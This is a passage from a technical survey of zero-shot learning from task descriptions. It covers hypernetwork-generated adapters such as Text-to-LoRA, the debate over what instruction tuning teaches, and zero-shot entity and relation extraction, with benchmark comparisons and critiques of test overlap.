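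Here *Iₜ* is the *t*-th token of the instruction, *I*₍<*ₜ*₎ is the part before it, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Performance fell considerably without the penalty. Adding the same penalty to the usual method made that method worse at classification, so the gain depends on both parts.

On 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of difficult tests, the 11-billion-parameter flipped model averaged 55.2%, compared with 46.8% for T0 at the same size. That gap also reflects other changes to the training, so a fairer baseline is a 3-billion-parameter model that Ye and colleagues trained in the usual way on the same data. That model averaged 43.8%, compared with 48.6% for the flipped model of the same size.

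The effect on unseen labels was larger. Ye and colleagues rewrote the labels of three unseen tasks in 20 ways, such as "agree" and "disagree" for "yes" and "no". Averaged over these versions, the flipped 3-billion-parameter model beat the larger T0 by 10.8 to 19.7 F1 points, depending on the task. T0 still did better with familiar labels. On RTE, an entailment test with yes-or-no answers, it scored 80.9 F1, against 72.2 for the flipped model of the same size.

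Flipped Learning needs a list of candidate labels, so it suits classification better than extraction or free writing. It also needs a clear division between the instruction and the input, which many prompts lack.

### Turning a description into weights

In the methods so far, the model reads the description as part of its prompt, and its weights stay the same from task to task. A second network, called a hypernetwork, can instead use the description to produce weights for the model.

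Ye and Ren did this in Hypter, which made a small gain on ZEST by adding an adapter to each layer of BART. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, here two linear layers with a nonlinear step between them. Ye and Ren first trained BART on all the tasks and froze it. They then repeatedly drew one task, used the hypernetwork to generate adapters from its description, and updated the hypernetwork to reduce BART's errors on that task. On a second test, whose descriptions were types of question such as "what country", Hypter raised BART-large's mean F1 from 79.3 to 79.7. It brought no improvement on ZEST when Ye and Ren halved the number of training tasks. This makes sense, because each task is only one example for the hypernetwork.

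Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-LoRA*, applied the idea to a more recent model and a larger set of tasks. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a common way of fine-tuning a model cheaply. It leaves a weight matrix *W* as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* is *m* × *n*, *B* is *m* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *n*, where the rank *r* is small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, *B* and *A* together contain about 66,000 numbers, while *W* contains 16.8 million. *PRISP* (2026), a later paper on personalising models, describes Text-to-LoRA as a function that takes a description *t* and returns a pair (*A*, *B*) for every layer it adapts.

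Charakorn and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on 479 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions. A separate model first turns the description into a vector, from which the hypernetwork generates the adapters in one step. DeepLearning.AI's article *LoRA Adapters On Tap* gives these average accuracies for Mistral-7B-Instruct, where the eight benchmarks leave out one test of mathematics and one of programming:

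| Version of the model | Ten benchmarks | Eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 55.8 | 60.0 |
| No adapter, task description in the prompt | 60.6 | – |
| One adapter trained on all 479 tasks | 66.3 | 71.9 |
| Text-to-LoRA | 67.7 | 73.9 |
| Adapter trained on examples of each benchmark | – | 75.8 |

Training on examples adds 15.8 points, and Text-to-LoRA adds 13.9 without using any examples from the benchmark. A single adapter trained on all 479 tasks adds 11.9, so most of the gain comes from ordinary training on many tasks. Generating separate weights for each description adds between one and two points.

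Charakorn and colleagues report on their conference poster that mismatched descriptions lowered the scores, so the description does have some effect. According to The Decoder's *New method adapts language models without training*, vague descriptions also hurt performance, and the method fell further behind trained adapters on complex tasks unlike those in its training data.

Charakorn and colleagues also tried training the hypernetwork to copy existing adapters, but it averaged 61.8% on new tasks, against 66.3% for a hypernetwork trained on task answers. Part of the difficulty may be that two adapters with very different weights can do the same thing. For any invertible *r* × *r* matrix *M*, the pair *BM* and *M*⁻¹*A* has the same product as *B* and *A*.

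The later method *LoRAGen* addresses this by comparing the products. With FLAN-T5-large, its adapters for familiar tasks performed 96.0% as well as adapters trained on examples. It scored 40.2% on unseen tasks, better than earlier methods but still low. According to *vSFT* (2026), researchers have since generated adapters from documents, code repositories and agents' skills. *vSFT* itself uses a supervisor's verbal feedback.

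### Does instruction tuning teach new tasks?

Instruction tuning may teach a model new abilities that it then applies to related tasks, or it may make abilities the model already has from pretraining easier to elicit with a description. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) is closer to the second view, describing fine-tuning as a way to elicit instruction following with far fewer resources than pretraining requires.

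The small amount of training supports this view. FLAN's tuning took less than 2% as many steps as its pretraining, and Tk-Instruct gained nothing from more than 64 examples per task. Learning many unfamiliar skills would probably take more training. The results on sentence completion also support this view, because tuning did little where the model could already do the task without an instruction.

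Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tested the question more directly. They instruction-tuned 90 models, starting from Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Mistral 7B. How well the tuned models did without examples correlated significantly, across tasks, with how well the untuned models did with examples in the prompt. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining data limits what both kinds of model can do, and that the choice of tuning tasks also has some influence.

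The correlation is not strong enough evidence for this conclusion. Some tasks are easier than others, and both kinds of model would do better on those even if the tuned models had learned a great deal from tuning. The correlation also does not show where the limit lies, since a tuned model could improve on every task without changing their order of difficulty.

Other results show that models do learn something during tuning. Training on more families of tasks improved scores on held-out families, which would be surprising if any small amount of tuning could release the same abilities. The 3-billion-parameter models trained only on examples used definitions poorly, so using a definition seems to be partly a learned skill. T0 also learned its unhelpful preference for "yes" and "no" during tuning.

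The Sokoban experiment shows the reverse process. Early in fine-tuning, the models usually answered with the new names for the moves, but they stopped as training on one fixed prompt continued, so the training suppressed an ability they already had. Text-to-LoRA can teach little through the description itself, because a sentence or two contains little information about how to do a task. *SHINE* (2026), a method for putting whole documents into a model's weights, similarly describes Text-to-LoRA as changing a model's style or bringing out latent behaviour, and its own aim as adding knowledge.

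The two accounts are therefore partly compatible. In these experiments, tuning seems to have taught models how to use a description, while most of what they needed to carry out a held-out task came from pretraining. This judgement applies to models with at most 137 billion parameters, mostly from 2023 or earlier, and not to later models trained extensively by reinforcement learning. A stronger test would use a model whose pretraining text is public, so that researchers could pick tasks known to be absent from it and see whether tuning on other tasks lets the model do them.

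## Can models find entity types they were not trained on, and how new are those types?

Named entity recognition means finding the stretches of text, or spans, that mention certain types of thing and assigning a type to each span. The task description can be as short as a list of type names, and researchers can test models on dozens of labelled datasets with different lists.

Take the sentence "In May, Alice Moreno closed Bear Creek Campground after a lab found giardia in the storage tank." The right answers depend on whether the list is an ordinary one or one that a water inspector might write:

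| Span | Ordinary list: person, location, date | Inspector's list: campground, waterborne parasite, water fixture |
|---|---|---|
| May | date | – |
| Alice Moreno | person | – |
| Bear Creek Campground | location | campground |
| giardia | – | waterborne parasite |
| storage tank | – | water fixture |

The list of entity types determines which spans of text count as entities and what to call them. A traditional system learns one list from labelled sentences and can't use a different one. Newer systems take the list as part of their input.

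An answer usually counts as correct only if the type and both ends of the span match the annotation. Most studies report micro-F1, which pools the answers for all types before calculating precision and recall, so common types have more influence than they do in macro-F1. The exact-match rule can mark a reasonable answer wrong. In *UniversalNER*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the example of the search "any asian cuisine around". Their model extracted "asian cuisine" for the type "cuisine", but the annotators had marked only "asian". Giving half credit for such overlaps raised the model's average on seven datasets from 53.4 to 56.7.

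### UniversalNER: learning from a larger model's annotations

Instruction tuning usually gets its variety from many different tasks. Zhou and colleagues kept to one task and varied the entity types instead:

1. They took 50,000 short passages from the Pile, a large collection of English text that developers use for pretraining.
2. They asked OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, to list every entity in each passage with its type. The prompt gave no list of types, so the model chose the names itself.
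3. After filtering, they had 45,889 passages with 240,725 entities of 13,020 types, from "person" to "immune response".
4. They turned each passage into a conversation that asks about one type at a time, with a JSON list of entities as each answer.
5. They added questions about types that do not occur in the passage, with an empty list as the answer.
6. They fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on these conversations.

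Across 43 datasets, the two models averaged 41.7 and 43.4 F1, compared with 34.9 for the ChatGPT model that had annotated their training data. On the seven datasets most often used for zero-shot tests, the 7-billion-parameter model beat ChatGPT, which scored 47.5, only when its training included examples whose correct answer was an empty list. It scored 53.4 with those examples and 31.5 without them.

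Nearly all of the gap on these seven datasets comes from one set of film queries, on which ChatGPT scored only 5.3. Both models average about 55 on the other six. The result on 43 datasets is better evidence because UniversalNER led in all nine subject areas.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a version on short definitions instead of type names. It scored 11.8 points lower on average than the version trained on names, perhaps because the test datasets all use names of one or two words. But its answers were more consistent in the one example they published of rewording a type name.

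### GLiNER: matching type names to spans

A model that writes out its answers one token at a time is slow, and UniversalNER also needs a separate question for each type. Zaratiana, Tomeh and colleagues (2023), in *GLiNER*, used the same training data but replaced writing with matching. Their model works as follows:

1. The input is the list of type names, each with a marker in front of it, followed by the text.
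2. An encoder, DeBERTa-v3, reads all of this together and produces a vector for each marker and each word. The vectors depend on the words on both sides.
3. A small network turns the vector for each type's marker into a type vector *qₜ*.
4. Another small network turns the vectors for the first and last words of each possible span, *i* and *j*, into a span vector *Sᵢⱼ*.
5. The score for each pair of span and type is φ(*i*, *j*, *t*) = σ(*Sᵢⱼ* · *qₜ*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1.
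6. The program considers only scores above 0.5. It takes the highest first and discards any span that overlaps one already chosen. A second setting allows one entity inside another.

If the dot product of the vectors for "Bear Creek Campground" and "campground" were 2, for example, the score would be 0.88 and the span would qualify. A dot product of −1 with "water fixture" would give 0.27, which is too low. GLiNER considers spans of up to 12 words. The 17-word sentence about the campground contains 138 such spans, so three types need 414 scores, which the model can compute in parallel.

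Training raises the scores of correct pairs and lowers those of all others. With *y* = 1 for a correct pair and 0 for any other, the loss is

*L* = −Σ [*y* log φ + (1 − *y*) log(1 − φ)]

Zaratiana and colleagues also added types from other passages as negative examples, much as Zhou and colleagues used empty lists. The formula does not depend on a fixed set of types. The encoder produces a vector for each new type name, so the model can score that type without further training.

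These are the results on the seven standard datasets. Five are from CrossNER and cover artificial intelligence, literature, music, politics and science. The other two are the MIT datasets, which consist of short queries.

| Model | Parameters | MIT Movie | MIT Restaurant | CrossNER average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) | not published | 5.3 | 32.8 | 58.9 |
| UniversalNER | 13 billion | 48.7 | 36.2 | 60.9 |
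| GoLLIE | 7 billion | 63.0 | 43.4 | 60.5 |
| GLiNER-L | 0.3 billion | 57.2 | 42.9 | 65.3 |

GLiNER-L had the best average over all seven, at 60.9. A version with 90 million parameters scored 55.4, about the same as UniversalNER with 13 billion. Since both were trained on the same annotations, matching seems to need far fewer parameters for this task. On 20 datasets, GLiNER-L led the 7-billion-parameter UniversalNER by only about two points, and it did worse on tweets.

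### GoLLIE: reading the annotation guideline

A type name leaves many cases open. The news dataset ACE05 counts pronouns such as "she" as persons, while CoNLL-2003, another news dataset, does not. Human annotators have written guidelines for such cases, so Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023), in *GoLLIE*, trained a model to use them. GoLLIE is a fine-tuned version of Code-LLaMA, a model trained on program code, and it represents each type as a Python class. The inspector's first type might look like this:

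```python
@dataclass
class Campground(Entity):
    """A site where visitors may stay overnight in a tent or
    camper. Annotate the full name. Exclude picnic areas."""
    span: str  # Such as: "Bear Creek Campground", "Elk Flats"
```

The guideline goes in the note below the class name, and a comment lists typical mentions. The text follows the classes, and the model then completes a list with items such as `Campground(span="Bear Creek Campground")`.

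A model could ignore the guideline and rely on the class name, or learn to recognise each training dataset. To prevent this, Sainz and colleagues changed the prompt throughout training. They shuffled the classes, removed some of them along with their answers, reworded the guidelines, varied the typical mentions and sometimes replaced class names with placeholders such as "LABEL_1".

GoLLIE was trained mostly on news and biomedical text and tested on other subjects. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 55.3 F1 on new datasets for entities and events. The same base model trained without guidelines, typical mentions or the other changes scored 42.3. On the datasets used for training, the two models scored almost the same, at 73.0 and 73.3, presumably because labelled examples already convey the rules.

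Guidelines helped most where a type's name was vague. For "task" in texts about artificial intelligence, F1 rose from 2.7 to 63.9, and for "trailer" in queries about films it rose from 0 to 76.4. Guidelines helped much less where the model had learned to label the same entities differently. The training datasets had no type for political parties and labelled them as organisations. GoLLIE often did the same even when the list of types included "political party", although the guideline for that type raised its F1 from 11.2 to 34.9. GoLLIE also usually labelled scientists as "person", although the guideline reserved that type for people who were not scientists.

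The methods meant to force the model to read the guideline contributed surprisingly little. Sainz and colleagues removed them one at a time and found that the placeholders, rewording and shuffling had no statistically significant effect. Another method, removing some of the classes, helped slightly. Typical mentions mattered far more, and leaving them out lowered the score from 55.3 to 49.9. The 13-point gain is therefore not due to definitions alone.

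Sainz and colleagues also used "zero-shot" somewhat loosely. Where a dataset had no public guidelines, experts wrote them after looking at labelled examples from its development set, and some of the typical mentions came from its training set. GoLLIE did not train on these datasets, but their labelled examples influenced some of the descriptions it received.

### General and specialised models in 2026

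Recent systems combine these ideas with newer base models. *SAM-NER* (Cai, Gan and colleagues, 2026) divides the task into stages, mainly using Llama3-8B. Two fine-tuned extractors propose spans, and the program drops any single-word span that only the less reliable extractor proposed. A classifier then puts each remaining span into one of 14 broad categories, such as person or medicine. Finally, an unmodified language model compares that category's definition with those of the requested types and picks the best match.

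SAM-NER averaged 66.3 on CrossNER, one point above GLiNER-L, an encoder with a small fraction of SAM-NER's parameters. The average was 64.3 when Qwen2.5-7B replaced Llama in all but one stage. A version that skipped the broad categories and the comparison of definitions averaged 56.2, so the intermediate step helped a model of this size.

In *DE-NER*, Zhang and Liu (2026) tried to improve a general model's results by having language models question each other. A fine-tuned Mistral-7B asks about doubtful entities, a second model answers from the text, and a third revises the list. On CoNLL-2003, two rounds of questions raised gpt-3.5-turbo's score from 70.6 to 74.0. GPT-4o-mini improved only from 75.5 to 76.2, and Mistral-7B fell from 36.9 to 25.6 when it also had to answer and revise. Zhang and Liu conclude that the method benefits from larger models, but the gain was smaller for the better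 of the two OpenAI models. The experiment provides little evidence about unfamiliar types because CoNLL-2003 has only four types (person, location, organisation and miscellaneous).

In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) asked whether models that generate text can match traditional systems when both have labelled data. They fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters from the LLaMA, Qwen, Granite and Gemma families, so these results are not zero-shot. The best model scored 93.9 on CoNLL-2003, slightly above the 93.6 of the best traditional system in the comparison. On GENIA, a molecular biology dataset, the best generative model was four points behind.

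On two general datasets, the models averaged 91.9 F1 when they put brackets around entities in the original sentence, but 53.9 when they had to give each entity's character positions in JSON. A general model may therefore score low because of how it has to report entities, even if it can recognise them.

Scores also depend on the prompt. On CoNLL-2003, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 52.5 in Zhou and colleagues' tests and 70.6 with Zhang and Liu's basic prompt. This 18-point difference is much larger than most gaps between specialised systems. *What Matters When Building Universal Multilingual Named Entity Recognition Models?* (2026) uses a typical procedure for general models, prompting them once per sentence with every label, giving no examples, asking for no reasoning, and discarding any answer that does not occur word for word in the text. This is a fair test of a single pass with a simple prompt,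 but it does not show the best a model can do.

Small specialised models thus beat the general models of 2023 at low cost. None of these zero-shot comparisons includes a frontier model from 2026, so they cannot show whether specialised models are still more accurate.

The newest comparison also covers only specialised systems. *Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduced CALON, an encoder built from Qwen3-0.6B. Like GLiNER, it scores spans against types, but the types compete for each span, with "none of these" as an option. CALON averaged 61.5 F1 on 15 datasets, and the next best system, GLiFormer, averaged 55.1. On CrossNER the two were nearly level, at 67.8 and 67.6. GoLLIE scored 52.7 there, well below its original 60.5. The rerun left out the typical mentions, which may explain much of the drop, given their effect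 in GoLLIE's own tests.

### How unseen are the unseen types?

The usual zero-shot test holds out whole datasets, but a type from a held-out dataset may still occur in the training data. In *FAMILIARITY*, Golde, Haller and colleagues (2024) checked five large, automatically built training datasets. Three of them, including UniversalNER's, contained more than 80% of the entity types in the seven standard tests. Most of the types behind the scores for UniversalNER and GLiNER in the table above were therefore not new to either model.

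Counting exact matches still misses types that are nearly the same. A model trained on "location" and tested on "place" has no exact match, though it has had almost all the practice it needs. Golde and colleagues designed the Familiarity metric to include such cases. For each test type *z*:

1. An embedding model turns *z* and every training type into vectors. The similarity of two types is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, with negative values set to zero.
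2. Each similarity goes into a list once for every time that training type is mentioned in the data.
3. The list is sorted from high to low and cut off after the first *K* = 1,000 values, *s*₁, *s*₂, … *s*_K.
4. A weighted average gives the most weight to the top of the list:

Familiarity(*z*) = Σ*ₖ* (*sₖ* / *k*) / Σ*ₖ* (1 / *k*)

The score for a whole test is the average over its types. It is close to 1 if the training data contains many mentions of the same types, and close to 0 if it contains nothing similar.

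Suppose that "place" has a similarity of 0.8 to "location" and 0.5 to the next closest type, "building". These values are only for illustration. If the training data has 400 mentions of locations and at least 600 of buildings, the first 400 values are 0.8 and the other 600 are 0.5. The sum of 1/*k* is 6.57 over the first 400 positions and 7.49 over all 1,000, so the remaining positions contribute 0.92:

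Familiarity("place") = (0.8 × 6.57 + 0.5 × 0.92) / 7.49 ≈ 0.76

With only 10 mentions of locations and at least 990 of buildings, familiarity would be 0.62. Familiarity therefore depends on the number of mentions in training, though the first few matter most. Under exact matching, "place" would count as completely new in both cases.

To see whether the metric predicts performance, Golde and colleagues trained the GLiNER design on each of the five datasets and tested it on the seven standard ones. The correlation in the last column ranges from −1 to 1 and shows how closely F1 follows Familiarity across test types.

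| Training dataset | Familiarity | Average F1 | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERetrieve | 0.563 | 28.7 | 0.517 |
| LitSet | 0.695 | 38.0 | 0.340 |
| NuNER | 0.893 | 55.1 | 0.299 |
| PileNER (UniversalNER's data) | 0.887 | 56.8 | 0.310 |
| AskNews | 0.899 | 58.5 | 0.457 |

Datasets with more familiar types gave much better results, but they also differ in other ways. Language models annotated the last three, while the first two come from knowledge bases, and LitSet has less than one marked entity per sentence. Within each dataset, the correlation between Familiarity and F1 is moderate. A straight-line relationship can account for 9% to 27% of the variation in F1 (the squared correlation), so other factors must explain much of what makes a type easy or hard.

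A second experiment avoids some of these differences. Golde and colleagues filtered the training types in NuNER and PileNER, keeping either those similar to the test types, those moderately similar or those dissimilar. Using similar rather than dissimilar types raised F1 by 18 to 19 points on NuNER and by 13 to 14 points on PileNER, depending on how they selected the types. However, the moderately similar types from PileNER gave lower scores than the dissimilar ones. The gap between similar and dissimilar types is about as large as the one between GoLLIE with and without guidelines. A new system could therefore appear to generalise better only because its training types are closer to the test types.

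For types that occurred in both training and test data, each tenfold increase in training mentions also went with a gain of about 4 to 8 F1 points. Wang and colleagues found no consistent gain of this kind with CALON. Its training set contains every entity type in its tests by name, so they describe their benchmarks as tests of transfer to new subjects and annotation rules. Adding descriptions to the type names changed CALON's average for each group of datasets by only one to three points, perhaps because the names were already in its training data.

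A more direct test holds out the types themselves. In *NER Retriever*, Shachar, Katz and colleagues (2025) built a search system to return every paragraph mentioning an entity of a type the user names, such as "dinosaur". They trained a small network on 400 fine-grained types to bring LLaMA 3.1 8B's internal vectors for mentions closer to those for their type names, then tested it on 100 other types. They measured R-precision, the share of the top *R* results that are correct, where *R* is the number of correct paragraphs in the collection. The system scored 0.28, about the same as keyword search at 0.27, and 0.34 when it was given the entity spans. These figures are not comparable with F1, and the test paragraphs were labelled by software. But they suggest that performance on new, narrow types can be much weaker than the standard tests imply. The system beat keyword search on two other datasets.

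### Exposure during pretraining

Familiarity covers only the data used to train a model for entity recognition, not its pretraining data, as Golde and colleagues acknowledge. Li and Flanigan found signs that models had been exposed to test tasks in classification, and the same risk exists in entity recognition because many of its popular datasets have been public for years.

A released model may also have been fine-tuned on a dataset that is supposed to be new to it. InstructUIE, an 11-billion-parameter model for information extraction, scored 21.0 on MIT Restaurant when its developers held that dataset out of training. Wang and colleagues tested a released version whose training list included MIT Restaurant and got 80.9, which is clearly not a zero-shot score. MIT Movie was also on the list, but the released version scored only 52.8 on it, compared with 63.0 in the original zero-shot test.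 The two evaluations used different set-ups, so training on the test datasets cannot explain all of these differences.

Zhan and colleagues tested for memorisation by replacing the four type names in CoNLL-2003 with the letters A to D. After fine-tuning, this changed average F1 by less than 0.2 points, with or without an explanation of each letter. Results were similar on CleanCoNLL, a corrected version of the dataset that is unlikely to have appeared in pretraining in its final form. They conclude that the models do not depend on remembered pairs of entities and labels.

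This is reasonable evidence about fine-tuned models, but it does not show that they can learn a type from a description. The models could learn what each letter meant from about 14,000 training sentences, and they did just as well without the explanations. The letters and their explanations would make a much better zero-shot test without fine-tuning, because neither the type names nor labelled sentences could supply the meaning. Researchers have run related tests on classification by giving familiar labels new definitions.

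## Can models recognise relation types they were not trained on?

A relation type links two entities, so a model has to correctly identify both entities and the link between them. A water inspector might ask for two relation types, "closed by" and "found in", from the earlier sentence "In May, Alice Moreno closed Bear Creek Campground after a lab found giardia in the storage tank." The right answers are Bear Creek Campground → closed by → Alice Moreno, and giardia → found in → storage tank.

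Direction matters because Alice Moreno closed the campground, not the other way round. Most pairs have none of the requested relations. The five entities in the sentence make 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs, and only two are answers. Sentences can also share most of their important words and still express different relations. "A lab tested the storage tank for giardia" mentions the same two entities, but the inspector cannot learn from it whether the lab found any.

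Researchers use the name "relation extraction" for two tasks of very different difficulty. In relation classification, the model names the relation between two entities already marked in the text. In end-to-end extraction, it must also find the entities and decide which pairs have a relation.

### Turning relations into questions

An early zero-shot test falls between these two tasks. In *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) gave a model a sentence, one entity and a relation type, and asked it to find the other entity. They expressed each relation type as a question. For "educated at", one question was "What is x's alma mater?", with the entity's name in place of x. The relation holds between x and any answer the sentence contains, and the model should return nothing if there is no answer.

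Crowdworkers wrote the questions from example sentences, and other workers checked them. This left 1,192 questions for 120 relation types from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The work cost only about $1,250 because each question works for any entity. A program then combined the questions with Wikipedia sentences to make over 30 million examples. To make unanswerable examples, it paired a question about one relation with a sentence about another, such as "Who is Angela Merkel married to?" with a sentence about her being chancellor.

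The model was BiDAF, a neural network for reading comprehension that is much older than today's language models. It scores each of the *N* words in a sentence as a possible start and end of the answer. Levy and colleagues added one more position, *N* + 1, with a learned score of its own, to stand for "no answer". After the model converts the scores to probabilities,

*P*(answer runs from *i* to *j*) = *p*_start(*i*) × *p*_end(*j*)

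*P*(no answer) = *p*_start(*N* + 1) × *p*_end(*N* + 1)

The model returns the best span unless "no answer" is more probable. Separate tests held out entities, question wordings and whole relation types:

| New in the test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 87.7 | 91.3 | 89.4 |
| Question wordings | 84.4 | 81.9 | 83.1 |
| Relation types | 43.6 | 36.5 | 39.6 |

The model scored 86.6 on familiar wordings of the same questions, so new wordings lowered its score by only 3.5 points. New relation types were much harder. The model scored 39.6 on them, still well above the 12.2 from picking a random name in the sentence. When Levy and colleagues asked three questions about each relation and kept the most confident answer, the score rose to 41.1.

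They also trained a version that received an arbitrary code for each relation instead of a question. It scored 90.3 on new entities, slightly better than the version with questions, but only 4.3 on new relation types. A version given only the relation's name scored 33.4 on these new types. The wording therefore mattered mainly for relations that were not in the training data, much as GoLLIE's guidelines helped only on datasets it had not trained on.

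Part of the 39.6 comes from recognising the type of the answer rather than the relation. For example, the answer to "When was The Snow Hawk released?" is a date, so if a sentence contains only one date, the model can pick it without recognising the relation. Levy and colleagues examined 60 answerable questions and judged that the answer's type was the main clue in 58% of them. The model was right 73% of the time when the type was common, such as a date or a place, but only 18% of the time when it was specific to the relation, such as an opera singer's voice type. The last two percentages are each based on fewer than 20 questions, but the gap between them is large.

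### Matching sentences to relation descriptions

Chen and Li (2021), in *ZS-BERT*, took on the narrower task of relation classification, with both entities given. Their model compares a sentence with a written description of each relation:

1. A pretrained encoder turns each description into a vector. The description of "publisher" is "Organization or person responsible for publishing books, games or software".
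2. BERT reads the sentence and produces one vector for the whole sentence and one for each entity. A small network combines them into a single sentence vector of the same length as the description vectors.
3. Training brings the sentence vector closer to the description of the right relation than to the others.
4. For a new relation, the model needs only a description. It chooses the relation whose description vector has the largest inner product with the sentence vector.

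The main part of the training loss for a description *a* and a matching sentence *s* is

max(0, γ − *a* · *s* + *a* · *s*′)

where *s*′ is the best-scoring sentence in the same batch that does not match the description. Chen and Li set the margin γ to 7.5. If the right pair scores 12 and the wrong pair 6, for instance, the difference is 6 and the loss is 1.5. The loss reaches zero only when the right pair is ahead by 7.5. A second term trains the model to classify the relations in its training data.

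Chen and Li picked *m* relation types at random, removed all examples of them from training, and had the model choose among those *m* types in the test. They repeated this five times for each value of *m* and averaged the results. On FewRel, a dataset with 80 relation types, F1 fell from 77.9 with five held-out types to 57.3 with ten and 36.8 with fifteen.

This drop is partly due to chance, because a random guess is right 20% of the time with five options and less than 7% with fifteen. More options also make it more likely that two of them are close in meaning. For example, ZS-BERT labelled a video game's publisher as its "manufacturer". Chen and Li point out that "subsidiary" and "owned by" can even describe the same fact, in which case the right answer depends on the dataset's conventions.

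The protocol is easier than real use because the model never has to reject a pair as unrelated. Chen and Li discarded all the pairs without a relation, about 26% of the original data, when they prepared their other dataset, Wiki-ZSL. The held-out types may also closely resemble types seen in training, since a model tested on FewRel with five types held out has trained on 75 others. Golde and colleagues showed that such similarity matters a great deal for entity types, but Chen and Li did not measure its effect for relations.

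### Scoring every pair at once

ZS-BERT handles one pair of entities at a time. *GLiREL* (Boylan, Hokamp and Gholipour Ghalandari, 2025) adapts the design of GLiNER, which matches type names to spans, to classify all the pairs in a text together. Another program has to supply the entities. A small network combines the vectors of two entities into a pair vector, which the model scores against each relation name as GLiNER scores a span against a type name. The order of the entities affects the pair vector, so giardia → storage tank and storage tank → giardia can get different scores for "found in".

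On Wiki-ZSL with ten candidate relations, GLiREL processed 47.6 sentences a second on one GPU, compared with 1.4 for TMC-BERT, which needs a separate pass for each combination of entity pair and relation. Long documents are still a problem because *n* entities form *n*² − *n* ordered pairs, which is 2,450 pairs for 50 entities.

Boylan and colleagues also built a large training set by having Mistral 7B label the relations in 63,493 web texts without a fixed list of types. They removed labels that also occurred in the test datasets. The table compares GLiREL with and without this extra training, using the same protocol of *m* held-out types. ZSRE is a 2023 system that encodes texts and relation labels separately.

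| Dataset | *m* | ZS-BERT | ZSRE | GPT-4o | GLiREL | GLiREL with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FewRel | 5 | 77.9 | 96.5 | 89.2 | 81.2 | 94.2 |
| FewRel | 10 | 57.3 | 81.7 | 66.2 | 80.1 | 87.6 |
| FewRel | 15 | 36.8 | 67.8 | 70.7 | 70.4 | 84.5 |
| Wiki-ZSL | 5 | 72.0 | 95.5 | 80.0 | 62.8 | 83.3 |
| Wiki-ZSL | 10 | 60.7 | 86.7 | 68.4 | 68.9 | 83.7 |
| Wiki-ZSL | 15 | 34.3 | 65.3 | 41.6 | 60.9 | 73.9 |

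GLiREL beat GPT-4o in all six tests with the extra training but in only three without it, one of them by half a point. ZSRE was the best system with five held-out types, but its lead disappeared as the number of types grew. GPT-4o did better on FewRel with fifteen options than with ten, which suggests that the random choice of relations can shift a score by several points.

The comparison may also be unfair to GPT-4o. Its prompt included an instruction to answer "no relation" if none existed, but that answer is always wrong on these datasets. With fifteen types on Wiki-ZSL, its precision was 81.0 but its recall was only 32.1, as one would expect if it often gave that answer.

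Wiki-ZSL takes its labels from Wikidata, so a label can record a fact that the sentence does not express, and "no relation" would sometimes have been the better answer. In one example, the label for Jim Dickinson and Memphis is "place of death", but the sentence only mentions that a band recorded there with Dickinson as producer. Boylan and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using Wiki-ZSL as a main benchmark.

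### General models on given pairs

*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (Christou and Tsoumakas, June 2026) includes much newer general models in its comparison. The task is again to classify a given pair. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a list of the allowed label names, with no definitions or worked examples. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, had been trained on examples of the same labels and also had two examples in its prompt.

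The scores are micro-F1 over the relation types, excluding "no relation". A model still loses precision if it predicts a relation where there is none.

| Dataset | Relation types | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIDS | 4 | 79.1 | 79.9 | 88.3 |
| CoNLL04 | 5 | 92.6 | 91.9 | 99.3 |
| SemEval-2010 Task 8 | 9, in two directions | 71.0 | 70.9 | 85.6 |
| NYT11 | 24 | 64.9 | 69.2 | 79.2 |
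| TACRED | 41 | 53.1 | 44.5 | 64.7 |
| Re-DocRED | 96 | 55.9 | 52.3 | 72.4 |
| REBEL | 268 | 68.4 | 54.7 | 90.1 |
| Average | | 69.3 | 66.2 | 82.8 |

The small model scored highest on every dataset, but only the two general models were tested zero-shot. The result therefore shows how much labelled data helps, as Christou and Tsoumakas say, not that small models are better at recognising new relations. The two examples in the prompt were not decisive, since a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B averaged 82.1 without examples.

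The zero-shot scores still show that the general models were right nearly all the time with the five relation types of CoNLL04 and did much worse on most of the larger sets. The number of types cannot be the only reason, because both models scored higher on REBEL's 268 types than on TACRED's 41. About 79% of TACRED's pairs have no relation, which gives a model many chances to name one wrongly.

These scores are probably not the best the two general models could do. Christou and Tsoumakas left the reasoning effort at its default, which for GPT-5.4 meant none, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the label exactly. Label names such as "subsidiary" also don't include the annotation rules that the small model could learn from its examples. Newer models have overtaken both general models.

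### Finding entities and relations together

In end-to-end extraction, the model must also find the entities. Brokman, Ai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for End-to-End Zero-Shot Biomedical Relation Extraction with LLMs*, tested GPT-4-turbo and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on seven biomedical datasets. Each prompt described the task and the required JSON, and included a made-up example of the output. A relation counted as correct only if the text of both entities matched the annotation exactly.

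| Dataset | What the model had to extract | Relation types | GPT-4-turbo F1 | o1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE | Drugs and their adverse effects | 1 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| DCE | Beneficial drug combinations | 1 | 63.4 | 67.5 |
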